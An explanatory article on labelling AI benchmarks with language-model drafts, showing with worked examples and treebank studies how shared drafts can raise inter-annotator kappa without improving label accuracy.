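# Labelling benchmarks with a language model's help, and how to read inter-annotator kappa when it does

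## How labels are made with a model's help and what kappa measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, such as questions, images or conversations, that researchers use to compare AI models. Each item has a gold label, the answer treated as correct, and a model's score is usually the share of items where its answer matches that label. Traditionally, human annotators labelled each item by following written guidelines, and someone then settled their disagreements, a step called adjudication. Large language models can follow the same guidelines and propose a label in seconds, so benchmark builders increasingly use them for part of the work. The people who approve a label have often seen a model's proposal first.

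Benchmark builders usually support their labels by reporting how well the annotators agreed. The most common measure is Cohen's kappa (κ), which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960. It equals 1 when two annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Kappa is designed for annotators who judge separately. If both have seen the same model's answer, they may agree because of it, and kappa can then rise without the labels improving.

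### What a wrong gold label does to a score

Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, describe gold labels as the best reference available, usually made by experts following clear rules or taken from a record, such as who wrote a book. They warn that even a carefully built set can contain errors, which then look like mistakes by the model under test. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, found this problem in a task where a model must pick the dictionary sense in which a sentence uses a word. If an item is mislabelled, a model that picks the right sense is marked wrong. This hardly mattered when systems scored around 80%. The best models now score about 95% on the corrected test, and the top three model families are statistically indistinguishable,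 so a handful of wrong labels can decide which comes first.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Five of 100 items have wrong gold labels, and two models each answer 95 items correctly. Model A makes its five mistakes on correctly labelled items. It loses five points for those mistakes and another five for answering the mislabelled items correctly, so it scores 90. Model B makes its five mistakes on the mislabelled items and gives the same wrong answers as the gold labels, so it scores 100. A model that helped to write the labels could easily be in model B's position. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports inflated model scores when the ground truth consisted of labels that annotators made while seeing model suggestions.

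Land and Bikel (2026) found a model that resembles model B. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, they ran 114 models on seven benchmarks and flagged items on which stronger models match the gold label less often than weaker ones, a sign that the label is wrong. One highly ranked reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) agreed with these suspect labels 78% of the time, against 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel suspect that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers tuned it too closely to them. They also found that errors spread from one benchmark to the next, because builders often reuse older test sets and rarely revisit labels after release.

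Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, found a more extreme case. They reviewed all 400,000 scanned documents in the standard test of document classification and put the share of wrong labels at about 10.5%, ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. The best published score is 98.8%. If the test portion has the same error rate as the whole collection, a classifier that was right about every document would score only about 89.5%, so the leading model must be reproducing most of the errors. It could learn them because the training documents come from the same collection, and about 35% of the test documents have a near-duplicate in the training set.

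Errors are also more common where a benchmark is meant to be hard. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, examined the validation images of ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark that people have since relabelled. Among the images that all 66 tested classifiers got wrong and that had a clear relabelling, 61% had a wrong original label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Correcting labels can still have little effect on rankings. When Guo scored models against corrected labels on part of one such hard benchmark, the best model's accuracy changed by about one point and models in the top ten moved by at most two places.

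### Five ways a model enters the work

A draft label is one that a model proposes and an annotator sees before deciding. The label the annotator then chooses is an assisted label. A blind label is one that a person gives without seeing any model output or any other annotator's label for the item. The worry about assisted labels is anchoring, the pull of a judgment towards a value seen beforehand. How much anchoring can occur depends on the stage of labelling at which the model is used.

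**People correct the model's draft labels.** In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) had a language model label Polish texts for 24 emotions and other qualities. Two annotators then checked 40 text fragments while seeing the model's labels. They agreed with each other, and with the model, on 70% to 80% of the labels. When the researchers hid the model's labels, agreement fell slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so they showed the labels again and had the annotators check another 160 fragments. With only 40 fragments, the slight fall in agreement may be noise, or seeing the model's labels may have raised agreement.

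*MER-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of emotional memes, used the same arrangement. People verified, revised or rejected a model's drafts, keeping 3,117 of 6,695 candidates. Four annotators were assigned to each sample, and their agreement was between 0.69 and 0.81 on a version of kappa for more than two annotators, described in the paper as "substantial". These values don't show how much of the agreement came from the memes and how much from the drafts.

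**People label first, then revise after seeing the model's predictions.** The blind labels remain on record if someone saves them. In *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026), one annotator labelled conversations with a companion chatbot and later revisited those labels with the predictions of 20 models as a reference. In *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026), annotators judged what a sentence reveals about its speaker, such as age or diet, before anyone considered model output, to limit anchoring. A senior expert, rather than the original annotator, then reviewed a selection of the cases in which the model and annotator differed, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

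**Several models vote and people review the disputed items.** Philippov and colleagues used this method to repair their word-sense benchmark of 4,917 items. Eight variants of one language model voted on every item, and at least six of them disagreed with the existing label on 363 items. Three professional lexicographers reviewed those items separately, and a sense needed two of their three votes to become the gold label. They settled 307 items this way, changing the label on 211, and the other 56 were removed from the benchmark. The remaining 4,554 items kept their old labels with no new human check. The lexicographers could therefore correct errors only in the items the models had flagged, and Philippov and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the corrections towards readings that language models favour.

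When the model counts as the second annotator, the reported kappa measures agreement between a person and the model. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) describes a study that began this way, with fifty judgements on a five-level scale, and then replaced the model with a second person. The model had used only three of the five labels. Which pair had the higher kappa depended on the number of levels in the scale. With five levels, kappa was 0.42 with the model and higher with two people, though the paper gives the second value as 0.45 in one passage and 0.54 in another. When the researchers reduced the scale to two levels, kappa was 0.76 with the model and 0.68 with two people.

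A model in this role can also become the standard for judging annotators. *Auto-Features* (2026), which labels car adverts for the features they mention, used a model to relabel all 5,440 records and compared each of 44 annotator identities with the model. It removed two with very low agreement (κ of 0.03 and 0.23) and replaced the labels on their 30 records with the model's. Manual review confirmed that both had misread the task, so the removal was probably right. Agreement between people and model then rose from 0.687 to 0.693, while agreement among people did not change. Dropping the annotators who differ most from a model tends to raise agreement with that model even when those annotators were right.

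**The model adjudicates.** In *Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators*, Negi, Waskow and colleagues (2026) had three models mark the opinions in product and restaurant reviews. They then gave the text and all three sets of annotations to the model that had done best as an annotator, which wrote the final set. The researchers note that this may introduce self-selection bias, since the adjudicator may favour its own annotations. They conclude that such models are better suited to assisting human annotators than to replacing them.

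### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It is easy to understand but hard to compare between studies, because two people who guess will agree on about half the items when there are two equally likely labels and on only a third when there are three. A very common label raises the agreement expected from guessing further still. Kappa corrects for this:

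κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the agreement achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance. Suppose that annotators A and B each decide whether 100 conversations are harmful:

| | B: yes | B: no | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: yes | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| A: no | 5 | 45 | 50 |
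| Total for B | 45 | 55 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 45 = 85 items, so pₒ = 0.85. To find pₑ, kappa treats each annotator as someone who hands out labels at random but at their own usual rate. A says yes to 50% of the items and B to 45%, so both would say yes by chance on 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.225 of them. Both would say no on 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.275. The sum is pₑ = 0.50, and

κ = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

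The annotators achieved 70% of the possible agreement beyond chance. The gap between raw agreement and kappa can be wider. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), two experts separately labelled 100 chatbot responses, with a raw agreement of 77.5% but a kappa of 0.58.

Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators by counting how many pairs agree on each item. Krippendorff's alpha (α) also allows any number of annotators, handles missing labels, and can treat some disagreements as worse than others. Both estimate chance agreement from the pooled labels of all annotators instead of from each annotator's own rates. This usually makes little difference. For the table above, Fleiss's kappa is 0.699 and alpha is 0.701.

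### When is a kappa high enough?

In 1977 the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed names for ranges of kappa that many papers still use:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch's term |
|---|---|
| below 0 | poor |
| 0.00–0.20 | slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | substantial |
| 0.81–1.00 | almost perfect |

Researchers in computational linguistics have more often followed a stricter rule from content analysis, which accepts values above 0.80 as good and allows only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.80. The worked example's kappa of 0.70 is barely usable under this rule, though it counts as "substantial" by the other standard. Neither standard is based on a demonstration that labels become trustworthy at a given value. In their survey of these measures, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), Artstein and Poesio call choosing an adequate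 level "little more than a black art". They add that Krippendorff, who proposed the stricter rule, originally offered the 0.67 boundary with great caution and later described even 0.80 as a low standard.

### Reliability, validity and independence

A high kappa is evidence that labels are reliable, meaning that other annotators with the same guidelines would probably give the same labels. Labels are valid if they are right. Low reliability casts doubt on validity, since two people who give different labels to an item with only one correct answer cannot both be right. But labels can be reliable without being valid because, as Artstein and Poesio point out, two witnesses can share a prejudice and both be wrong. If two annotators misread a guideline in the same way, give the same wrong labels to ten items out of 100 and label the rest correctly, their kappa is 1 even though a tenth of their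 labels are wrong.

Checking validity requires a standard of correctness other than the annotators' agreement, and that standard may be open to dispute. The scanned-document collection was originally released without category definitions, so Larson and Leach had to supply criteria before they could count errors. Two independent relabellings of ImageNet put the share of wrong original labels at 11.1% and 15.7%, and Guo found that they agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of images.

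Kappa is evidence of reliability only if the annotators judged independently. It is meant to detect agreement that comes from the item and the guidelines, which both annotators have read, but agreement from any other shared source raises kappa just as much. Krippendorff therefore required annotators to work separately, and Artstein and Poesio regard labels reached by discussion or consultation between annotators as unusable for measuring reproducibility. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) shows how to clarify the guidelines while keeping the final labels independent. Ten annotators first labelled about 50 samples per dataset and raised questions, and the researchers revised the guidelines. Five annotators then labelled each of the 1,500 samples without access to one another's labels.

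Kappa's correction for chance does not remove the agreement caused by a shared draft, because pₑ depends only on how often each annotator uses each label, not on why they chose it for a particular item. Suppose that a program drafts a yes or no label for each of 100 items by tossing a coin, and that two annotators accept every draft without reading the items. If the coin gives 50 of each, pₑ is 0.50, as in the worked example. But pₒ is 1, so kappa is also 1, even though the labels are random. Real annotators correct some of the drafts, so the effect on a published kappa will normally be smaller.

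Keeping annotators apart is not enough to make their labels independent if they all see the same model output. The three lexicographers who reviewed the word-sense items could not see each other's choices, the old label or the source of any suggestion. But the screen highlighted the senses that the earlier annotation or the automatic systems had suggested. The lexicographers' instructions said that a highlight was not a hint and asked them to analyse the sentence themselves first. Philippov and colleagues accept that the highlights may still have anchored their choices.

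## Why a shared draft can raise kappa without better labels

This hypothetical example shows how kappa changes when annotators accept some draft labels and judge the other items themselves. It uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

### Two annotators who sometimes copy

Two annotators label items as harmful or harmless, and half of the items are actually harmful. Working alone, each annotator is right 80% of the time, whichever label is correct, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) and when both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so raw agreement is 0.68. Each uses each label half the time, so chance agreement is 0.50 and κ is 0.36.

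Now a language model supplies a draft label for every item. The draft is also right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent of the annotators' own errors. Each annotator copies the draft with the same probability, a = 0.6, on every item, independently of the other annotator, and otherwise judges alone.

| | Share of items | Agreement there | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both copy | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.360 |
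| One copies, the other judges alone | 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.326 |
| Both judge alone | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.109 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.795 |

When only one annotator copies, agreement is still 0.68, because the draft is as accurate as a person and its errors are just as independent. Overall agreement is 0.795 and chance agreement is still 0.50, so κ = (0.795 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.59. Agreement has risen from "fair" to "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale, but each annotator's accuracy is still 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.80.

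For a draft as accurate as the annotators, the general form is

κ(assisted) = a² + (1 − a²) κ(blind).

Both annotators copy the draft on a share a² of the items, and they always agree there. On the rest, they agree as often as they would have if they had labelled blind. Because a is squared, κ rises slowly at first and then faster as copying increases, reaching 0.42 at a = 0.3 and 0.88 at a = 0.9.

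The copying rate is lower than the share of drafts that annotators leave unchanged, because an annotator who judges alone still chooses the draft's label on 68% of items. At a copying rate of 60%, the share of final labels that match the draft is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.68, or 87%.

Voting theorists call this mechanism the "opinion leader" model, which dates from 1989. Each voter follows the leader with a fixed probability and otherwise votes independently. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, translated that probability into standard measures of correlation. If the leader is as accurate as the voters, the correlation between two votes, given the right answer, is the square of the probability of following, which is the a² in the formula above.

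In the voting model, copying also makes the majority label less accurate. Benchmark builders often take a majority vote as the gold label, and a majority is more accurate than its members only if they make different mistakes. Three blind annotators in the example would produce a correct majority label on 90% of items. With copying at 0.6, this falls to 83%, even though each annotator is still right 80% of the time and kappa has risen. Adding annotators would not solve the problem. When the draft is wrong, only 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of annotators give the right label, so a majority vote among many annotators repeats the draft's error. Under the threshold that Karge uses, a growing majority is guaranteed to converge on the right answer here only if the copying rate is below 0.375.

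### Better, worse and random drafts

A shared draft can raise κ even when it is less accurate than the annotators. If the draft is right only 60% of the time, an annotator who copies it and one who judges alone agree on 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 of items. Total agreement is then 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.56 + 0.16 × 0.68 = 0.738, which raises κ from 0.36 to 0.48. Annotator accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68. With a draft that is right 95% of the time, κ is 0.68 and accuracy is 0.89.

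| Draft accuracy | Copying rate | κ | Annotator accuracy | Accuracy that κ would imply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no draft | 0 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| 0.50 (coin flip) | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Kappa rises with all three drafts that annotators copy 60% of the time. Accuracy stays the same with one, falls by 12 points with another and rises by 9 points with the third. Readers therefore cannot tell from a rise in kappa alone whether accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same.

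The last column estimates accuracy from kappa, using a conversion that works well for blind labels. Bakeman (2022), in *KappaAcc*, argues that researchers should ask whether annotators are accurate enough, not whether kappa is big enough. His program finds how accurate two simulated annotators would have to be to produce the observed kappa. For two equally common labels, that accuracy is (1 + √κ) / 2. The relationship depends heavily on the number of labels. In Bakeman's example with five labels, a kappa of 0.61 corresponds to 82% accuracy, but with two equally common labels, 82% accuracy gives a kappa of only 0.41. The conversion assumes that the annotators judged independently, so with a shared draft it overestimates accuracy in every row. The error is largest for the 60% draft, where the conversion gives 84% and the actual accuracy is 68%.

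Kappa in the copying model has two parts, which explain the overestimate. If q is the annotators' accuracy after copying and d is the draft's accuracy, then

κ = (2q − 1)² + 4a²d(1 − d).

The first part is the kappa that two independent annotators of accuracy q would reach. The second is the extra agreement from copying the same draft, and equals four times the covariance that Karge derives for two voters with a common leader. With the 60% draft, the first part is 0.13 and the second 0.35, so almost three quarters of the kappa comes from the shared draft. With the 95% draft, the parts are 0.61 and 0.07. With a perfect draft, the second part would be zero, because all the agreement the draft produced would be on correct labels.

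A shared draft can also lower kappa. With a coin-flip draft and a = 0.2, both annotators copy on only 4% of items. On another 32%, one copies and the other judges the item, so they agree half the time. On the remaining 64%, neither copies and they agree 68% of the time. Total agreement is 0.04 + 0.32 × 0.50 + 0.64 × 0.68 = 0.635, so κ is 0.27. This lower kappa correctly signals worse labels, since accuracy has dropped to 0.74. But if the annotators copy more, kappa rises while accuracy keeps falling. At a = 0.6, the same coin flips give a κ of 0.42, above the blind value, and an accuracy of 0.62.

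An experiment with video labels shows that a rise in agreement can be hard to interpret. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2025) asked 18 annotators to mark events in surveillance-style clips and call them normal or abnormal. Each annotator labelled five clips with a model's drafts and five without. Drafts cut the average time by 23% and made annotators more consistent with one another, but agreement with a human consensus was about the same in both conditions. This resembles the case of the 80% draft. However, the consensus for each clip included the annotation being evaluated and was not an independent record of what happened. As Gutiérrez and colleagues point out, the added consistency could mean that annotators placed the start and end of events less arbitrarily, or that they had stopped expressing real differences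 of interpretation.

### How the assumptions change the result

Kappa rises further when annotators copy the draft more often on hard items. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, found in three preregistered experiments that people relied more on algorithmic advice as a task became harder. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a similar pattern in an exploratory analysis of 27 people solving visual puzzles. The odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer were about 42% lower for each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale.

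Blind annotators disagree most on hard items, so copying the draft there removes the most disagreement. Suppose half the items are easy and half hard, and annotators and draft are each right on 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones. Accuracy is then 80% whether or not annotators copy the draft, but κ changes. Blind κ is 0.45. If annotators copy the draft 60% of the time on every item, κ is 0.65. If they copy it 30% of the time on easy items and 90% on hard ones, κ is 0.83, which Landis and Koch would call "almost perfect".

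If annotators copy right drafts more often than wrong ones, the labels are better than the basic model predicts, but kappa may barely change. In the original example, where the draft is right 80% of the time, if annotators copy 65% of the right drafts and 40% of the wrong ones, they still copy 60% overall and kappa is still 0.59, but accuracy is 84% instead of 80%.

People seem able to be somewhat selective about what they copy from a model. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where the model was least confident. Human accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and did not change significantly where it was wrong, although random copying would have lowered accuracy there. However, accuracy had little room to fall, since people without help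 were right on only 28.4% of these difficult questions.

**Errors shared by people and the draft** raise both the blind and the assisted kappa, and narrow the gap between them. For example, if 10% of the items are misleading, both annotators and the draft could get all of them wrong. If each is independently right on 89% of the other items, overall accuracy is still 80%, but blind κ is 0.64 and assisted κ is 0.77. Copying adds 0.13 instead of the original 0.23, which makes the draft look less influential, and the blind kappa overstates the quality of the labels.

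Some overlap of this kind is likely, if only because certain items are hard for everyone. In the main test by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini was wrong on about 31% of questions, and the majority human answer was right on about half. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, the human majority would have been right and the model wrong on about 16% of questions, but the actual figure was 8.9%. Replacing one of the people with a second language model may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer.

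**Unequal label frequencies** lower κ but can enlarge the rise that copying causes. If only 10% of items are harmful and everyone is right 80% of the time on both harmful and harmless items, blind κ is 0.17. Copying a draft that is also 80% accurate, at a = 0.6, raises κ to 0.47, a gain of 0.30.

A draft that favours the common label can lower κ while raising accuracy. A program that labels every item harmless would be right on 90% of this set. If the annotators copied it 60% of the time, their accuracy would rise from 80% to 86%, while κ would fall from 0.17 to 0.06. They would also find only 32% of the harmful items, compared with 80% when working alone. In this case the fall in κ is a sign of a serious fault that accuracy alone would not show.

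### What would tell the cases apart

Blind labels on some of the same items supply much of the missing information. Builders who show model output only after a first judgement, as Gao and colleagues did, already have them. A blind kappa by itself is not enough, because it is 0.36 in the basic example whatever the draft. The useful comparison is how often blind labels and final labels match the draft:

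| Draft accuracy | Blind labels that match the draft | Final labels that match the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 56% | 82% |
| 0.80 | 68% | 87% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 91% |

If errors are independent, the blind kappa of 0.36 implies the annotators are 80% accurate when they work alone. The share of blind labels that match the draft then gives the draft's accuracy, and the increase in matches after annotators see the draft gives the copying rate. For the draft that is 80% accurate, matches rise by 19 of a possible 32 percentage points, which is a copying rate of about 0.6.

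This calculation fails if people and the draft share errors. In the example with misleading items, the blind kappa of 0.64 would imply an accuracy of 90% when the true figure is 80%. Items with known answers avoid this problem because they measure accuracy directly. Annotators who see drafts would score about 68%, 80% or 89% on them, depending on the draft. The known items must be similar to the rest, including in difficulty and in how often the draft is wrong.

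Asking more people to approve the same label is a weaker check. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, analysed a process in which reviewers can pass a proposed label, fail it or supply a new one. The reviewers may all share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers. The paper considers a bias just strong enough that reviewers pass a wrong label as often as unbiased reviewers pass a right one. Suppose the label starts with a 70% chance of being right and there is a 30% chance of such a bias. If the label is wrong and the bias is present, the estimated chance that the label is right settles at about 84%, however many reviews follow. A method that treats the reviews as independent becomes almost certain that the wrong label is right.

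Yang and colleagues proved that a new label can provide evidence that further reviews cannot, but only if the bias affects labelling and reviewing differently, relative to how well each identifies the right answer. Hiding the draft therefore helps if the draft causes the bias, but not if the item itself misleads everyone or the guidelines contain the mistake.

The puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues had both blind answers and known solutions. Participants were right on 37.0% of puzzles before they saw the AI's answer and on 49.8% afterwards, so seeing it helped on balance. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time. If that held for these puzzles, participants would have made the same gain by copying the AI's answer on about a third of them, chosen at random.

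## Treebanks made by correcting a parser

A treebank is a collection of sentences in which annotators have marked the grammatical structure. Part-of-speech tagging gives each word a category, such as noun or adjective. Dependency parsing links each word to the word it depends on, called its head, and names the relation between them, such as subject or object.

Programs called taggers and parsers can do both tasks, and many treebank builders have people correct a program's output instead of starting from plain text. The corrected sentences become the gold labels on which researchers test other taggers and parsers. Several teams have compared assisted labels with blind ones, so treebanks offer some of the most direct evidence on how a draft affects agreement and accuracy.

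### The Penn Treebank experiment

The case for correcting drafts goes back to the start of the Penn Treebank. This collection of over 4.5 million words of American English became the standard test for English parsers. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993) compared tagging by hand with correcting a tagger's output. Four annotators with graduate training in linguistics each tagged four 2,000-word texts by hand, then corrected the tagger's output on four more.

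| | Tagging by hand | Correcting drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per 1,000 words | 44 | 20 |
| Disagreement between annotators | 7.2% | 4.1% |
| Disagreement with a benchmark version | 5.4% | 4.0% |

Agreement was 92.8% by hand and 95.9% with drafts. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) cites this experiment but gives the second figure as 96.5%, which excludes one text full of a symbol that stood for chemical and other formulas. The guidelines had no rule for the symbol, and the annotators tagged it differently from each other.

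Marcus and colleagues concluded that correcting drafts was faster and produced more consistent and accurate annotations. They wrote that consistency "tells us nothing about the validity of the annotators' corrections", so they based their claim about accuracy on the lower rate of disagreement with the benchmark.

However, three features of the experiment favoured the drafts. The annotators always tagged by hand first, so they had more practice by the time they corrected. Their training included 15 hours of correcting and six of tagging. The benchmark also came from the Brown Corpus, an older tagged collection on which the tagger had been trained. The researchers converted the Brown tags to their own scheme and corrected them by hand, but any old error they missed could also appear in the tagger's drafts. An annotator who left such an error unchanged would have been marked correct.

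The paper is also inconsistent about how much the annotators improved the drafts. The tagger's output disagreed with the benchmark on 9.6% of words. For the corrected version, the paper gives 4.0% in one place and later 5.4%, which is also its figure for tagging by hand. With either figure, roughly half of the disagreement remained after correction.

### Three gold standards for the same sentences

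Berzak and colleagues tested directly whether a draft leaves its mark on the corrected labels. They used 360 sentences, or 6,979 words and punctuation marks, from essays by learners of English. Their five annotators were students who had spent two months in training and five months building a treebank of similar essays. For each sentence, the researchers assigned the five at random to different jobs:

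- One person annotated the sentence from scratch, and a second reviewed the result. This gave the human gold standard.
- A third person corrected the output of one parser, called Turbo.
- A fourth corrected the output of another parser, called RBG.
- The fifth later judged the three versions where they differed.

The reviewers did not know whether a person or a program had produced each annotation. To approve a word's labels, they had to delete a mark beside the word, which made it harder to overlook one.

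The researchers then scored both parsers against each gold standard. The labelled attachment score is the percentage of words for which a parser gives both the right head and the right relation.

| Gold standard | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Corrected from Turbo | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| Corrected from RBG | 84.42 | 87.87 |

The parsers are practically tied on the human gold standard. Turbo leads by 4.3 points on labels made by correcting Turbo's output, and RBG leads by 3.5 on labels made by correcting RBG's. A benchmark built by correcting either parser's output would therefore have made that parser look clearly better.

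Each parser also scores higher on the other's corrected output than on the human gold standard. Both parsers were trained on the same treebank and gave the same head and relation for about 87% of words, so a reviewer who kept Turbo's choice often kept RBG's too. On average, a parser gains 2.5 points when the gold labels come from correcting the other parser's output, which reflects a bias the two share, and another 3.9 points when they come from correcting its own, which reflects a bias specific to that parser. Together, these gains remove more than a third of a parser's apparent errors.

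A draft can lead a reviewer to a right answer that another person missed, so higher scores do not prove that the corrected labels are worse. The fifth annotator therefore compared the versions without knowing where each one came from. The judges preferred the human choice of head in 64% of the 444 cases where it differed from the Turbo-based version, and in 61% of the 435 cases where it differed from the RBG-based version. They also favoured the human choice for relations and parts of speech, although the part-of-speech preference over the RBG-based version was not statistically significant.

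These percentages give a rough estimate of lost accuracy. If the judges always chose correctly, the human version had 124 more correct heads than the Turbo-based version (1.8% of the text) and 99 more than the RBG-based one (1.4%). But each parser's score for heads rose by more than four points on its own corrected output. Slightly worse labels can therefore give one system a considerable advantage.

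The judges' preference depended strongly on whether one parser or both had proposed the disputed label. The next table shows how often the judges preferred the human gold-standard label when a reviewer had approved a parser's different label, with the number of cases in brackets.

| Who proposed the approved label | Part of speech | Head | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbo only | 85% (48) | 79% (122) | 81% (109) |
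| RBG only | 74% (42) | 78% (109) | 78% (108) |
| Both parsers | 52% (243) | 58% (424) | 52% (415) |

When only one parser had proposed the label, the label was usually a mistake that the reviewer should have caught. Accepting a wrong draft label is called undercorrection. When both parsers had proposed the label, the judges split almost evenly, except on heads, where they still preferred the human version significantly more often. Single-parser labels make up about a third of the disputed heads in this table but account for almost two thirds of the net preference for the human version.

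The even split on shared labels has more than one possible explanation. Two parsers that agree are more likely to be right, so some of these labels may correct errors in the human version. Other sentences may allow two reasonable analyses, of which the parsers consistently choose one. Labels for such sentences are no less accurate, but they still favour parsers over people who would have chosen the other analysis.

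Two people worked on each sentence of the human gold standard, but only one person worked on each parser's output. The second person changed the head or relation of about 5% of words, so part of the human version's advantage in quality may come from that extra check. The difference between the two parser-based versions is harder to explain this way, since each had one reviewer. The ranking of Turbo and RBG reversed depending on which parser had supplied the draft.

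### Agreement without a shared draft

Tired or hurried annotators who work from scratch make slips that a good draft would have prevented. Two annotators rarely make the same slip, so these slips lower agreement even when both understand the guidelines the same way.

Berzak and colleagues found a way to remove slips without giving annotators a shared draft. They took 300 sentences from the Penn Treebank's test section. Two people annotated each sentence from scratch, and two others each reviewed one of the annotations. The researchers call the result "scratch reviewed". A reviewer may well be anchored to the annotation under review, but nobody working on one version sees the other, so anchoring cannot pull the two versions towards each other.

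| Agreement on | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 94.78% | 95.65% |
| Head | 93.07% | 94.17% |
| Head and relation | 88.32% | 90.33% |

The review raised agreement on head and relation by two points, and the shared-draft effect can't explain any of that rise. Some disagreement remained after the second look. The annotators had trained together, so people from different groups would probably agree less. The method also needs four people for each sentence, so most projects can use it only on a sample.

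Taggers had scored over 97% on this collection for more than a decade, although people working separately agreed on only 95.65% of tags. A tagger can legitimately score above human agreement by learning the conventions of the gold labels and applying them more consistently than a person does. But annotators had made those gold labels by correcting a tagger's output, so some of the score could come from biases that taggers share. The agreement figures alone do not show how much.

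### Higher agreement with the same accuracy

Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2022), in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, reached a more favourable conclusion about drafts. They were preparing to annotate about two million words of Czech and wanted to know whether annotators should correct a parser's output. Four annotators worked in two fixed pairs on eight texts of 1,250 words. For each text, one pair corrected the parser and the other annotated from scratch, and the pairs changed roles from text to text. No one annotated the same text twice, so the study avoided the problem in the Penn experiment, where correcting always came second.

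The annotators had no other help on two of the texts. On the rest they could use automatic checks for breaches of the guidelines, an existing annotation of the same sentences for a different kind of structure, or both. Three of the results matter most here:

| Condition | Labelled attachment score | κ for relations |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, no other help | 94.5 | 0.96 |
| Parser's draft, no other help | 95.0 | 0.99 |
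| From scratch, with checks and the existing annotation | 96.8 | 0.99 |

With a draft, κ rose from 0.96 to 0.99, while accuracy changed by only half a point, which is within the margin of error. With checks and the existing annotation, κ rose by the same amount, but accuracy also improved by 2.3 points, a highly significant gain.

Mikulová and colleagues suggest that agreement rose because the parser influenced the annotators. The copying model likewise predicts that a draft raises agreement when it is as accurate as the people who see it. But the parser was less accurate than the annotators, so they must have rejected many of its errors rather than copying at random.

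The rise in kappa from 0.96 to 0.99 represents a drop of about three quarters in disagreement, though rounding makes that fraction somewhat uncertain. Kappa for relations covers only words to which both annotators gave the same head, and chance agreement is fixed at 1/25 because the scheme has 25 basic relations. The annotators therefore disagreed on about 3.8% of these relations without a draft and 1% with one.

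Some relations are much more common than others, so Cohen's formula would put chance agreement above 1/25 and kappa somewhat lower. This matters little when agreement is so high. If chance agreement were 15%, for example, the two values would be 0.99 and 0.95. But a kappa that assumes a uniform chance rate is not directly comparable with one calculated with Cohen's formula, and the gap can be large when agreement is lower and one label dominates.

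Drafts also saved a lot of time. When annotators had no other help, annotating from scratch took 801 minutes in total and correcting the parser took 471, a ratio of 1.7. Over all four types of support, the ratio was 1.4. The time saved varied widely between annotators, and in two of the sixteen comparisons an annotator was slower with a draft.

The finding on accuracy depends on how the researchers made the gold labels. They compared all four annotations of each text, two made with parser drafts and two without, and the guideline writers settled the differences. This procedure catches many parser errors that annotators accepted, because when both assisted annotators kept a wrong draft label, the guideline writers still reviewed it if either of the other two gave the right one.

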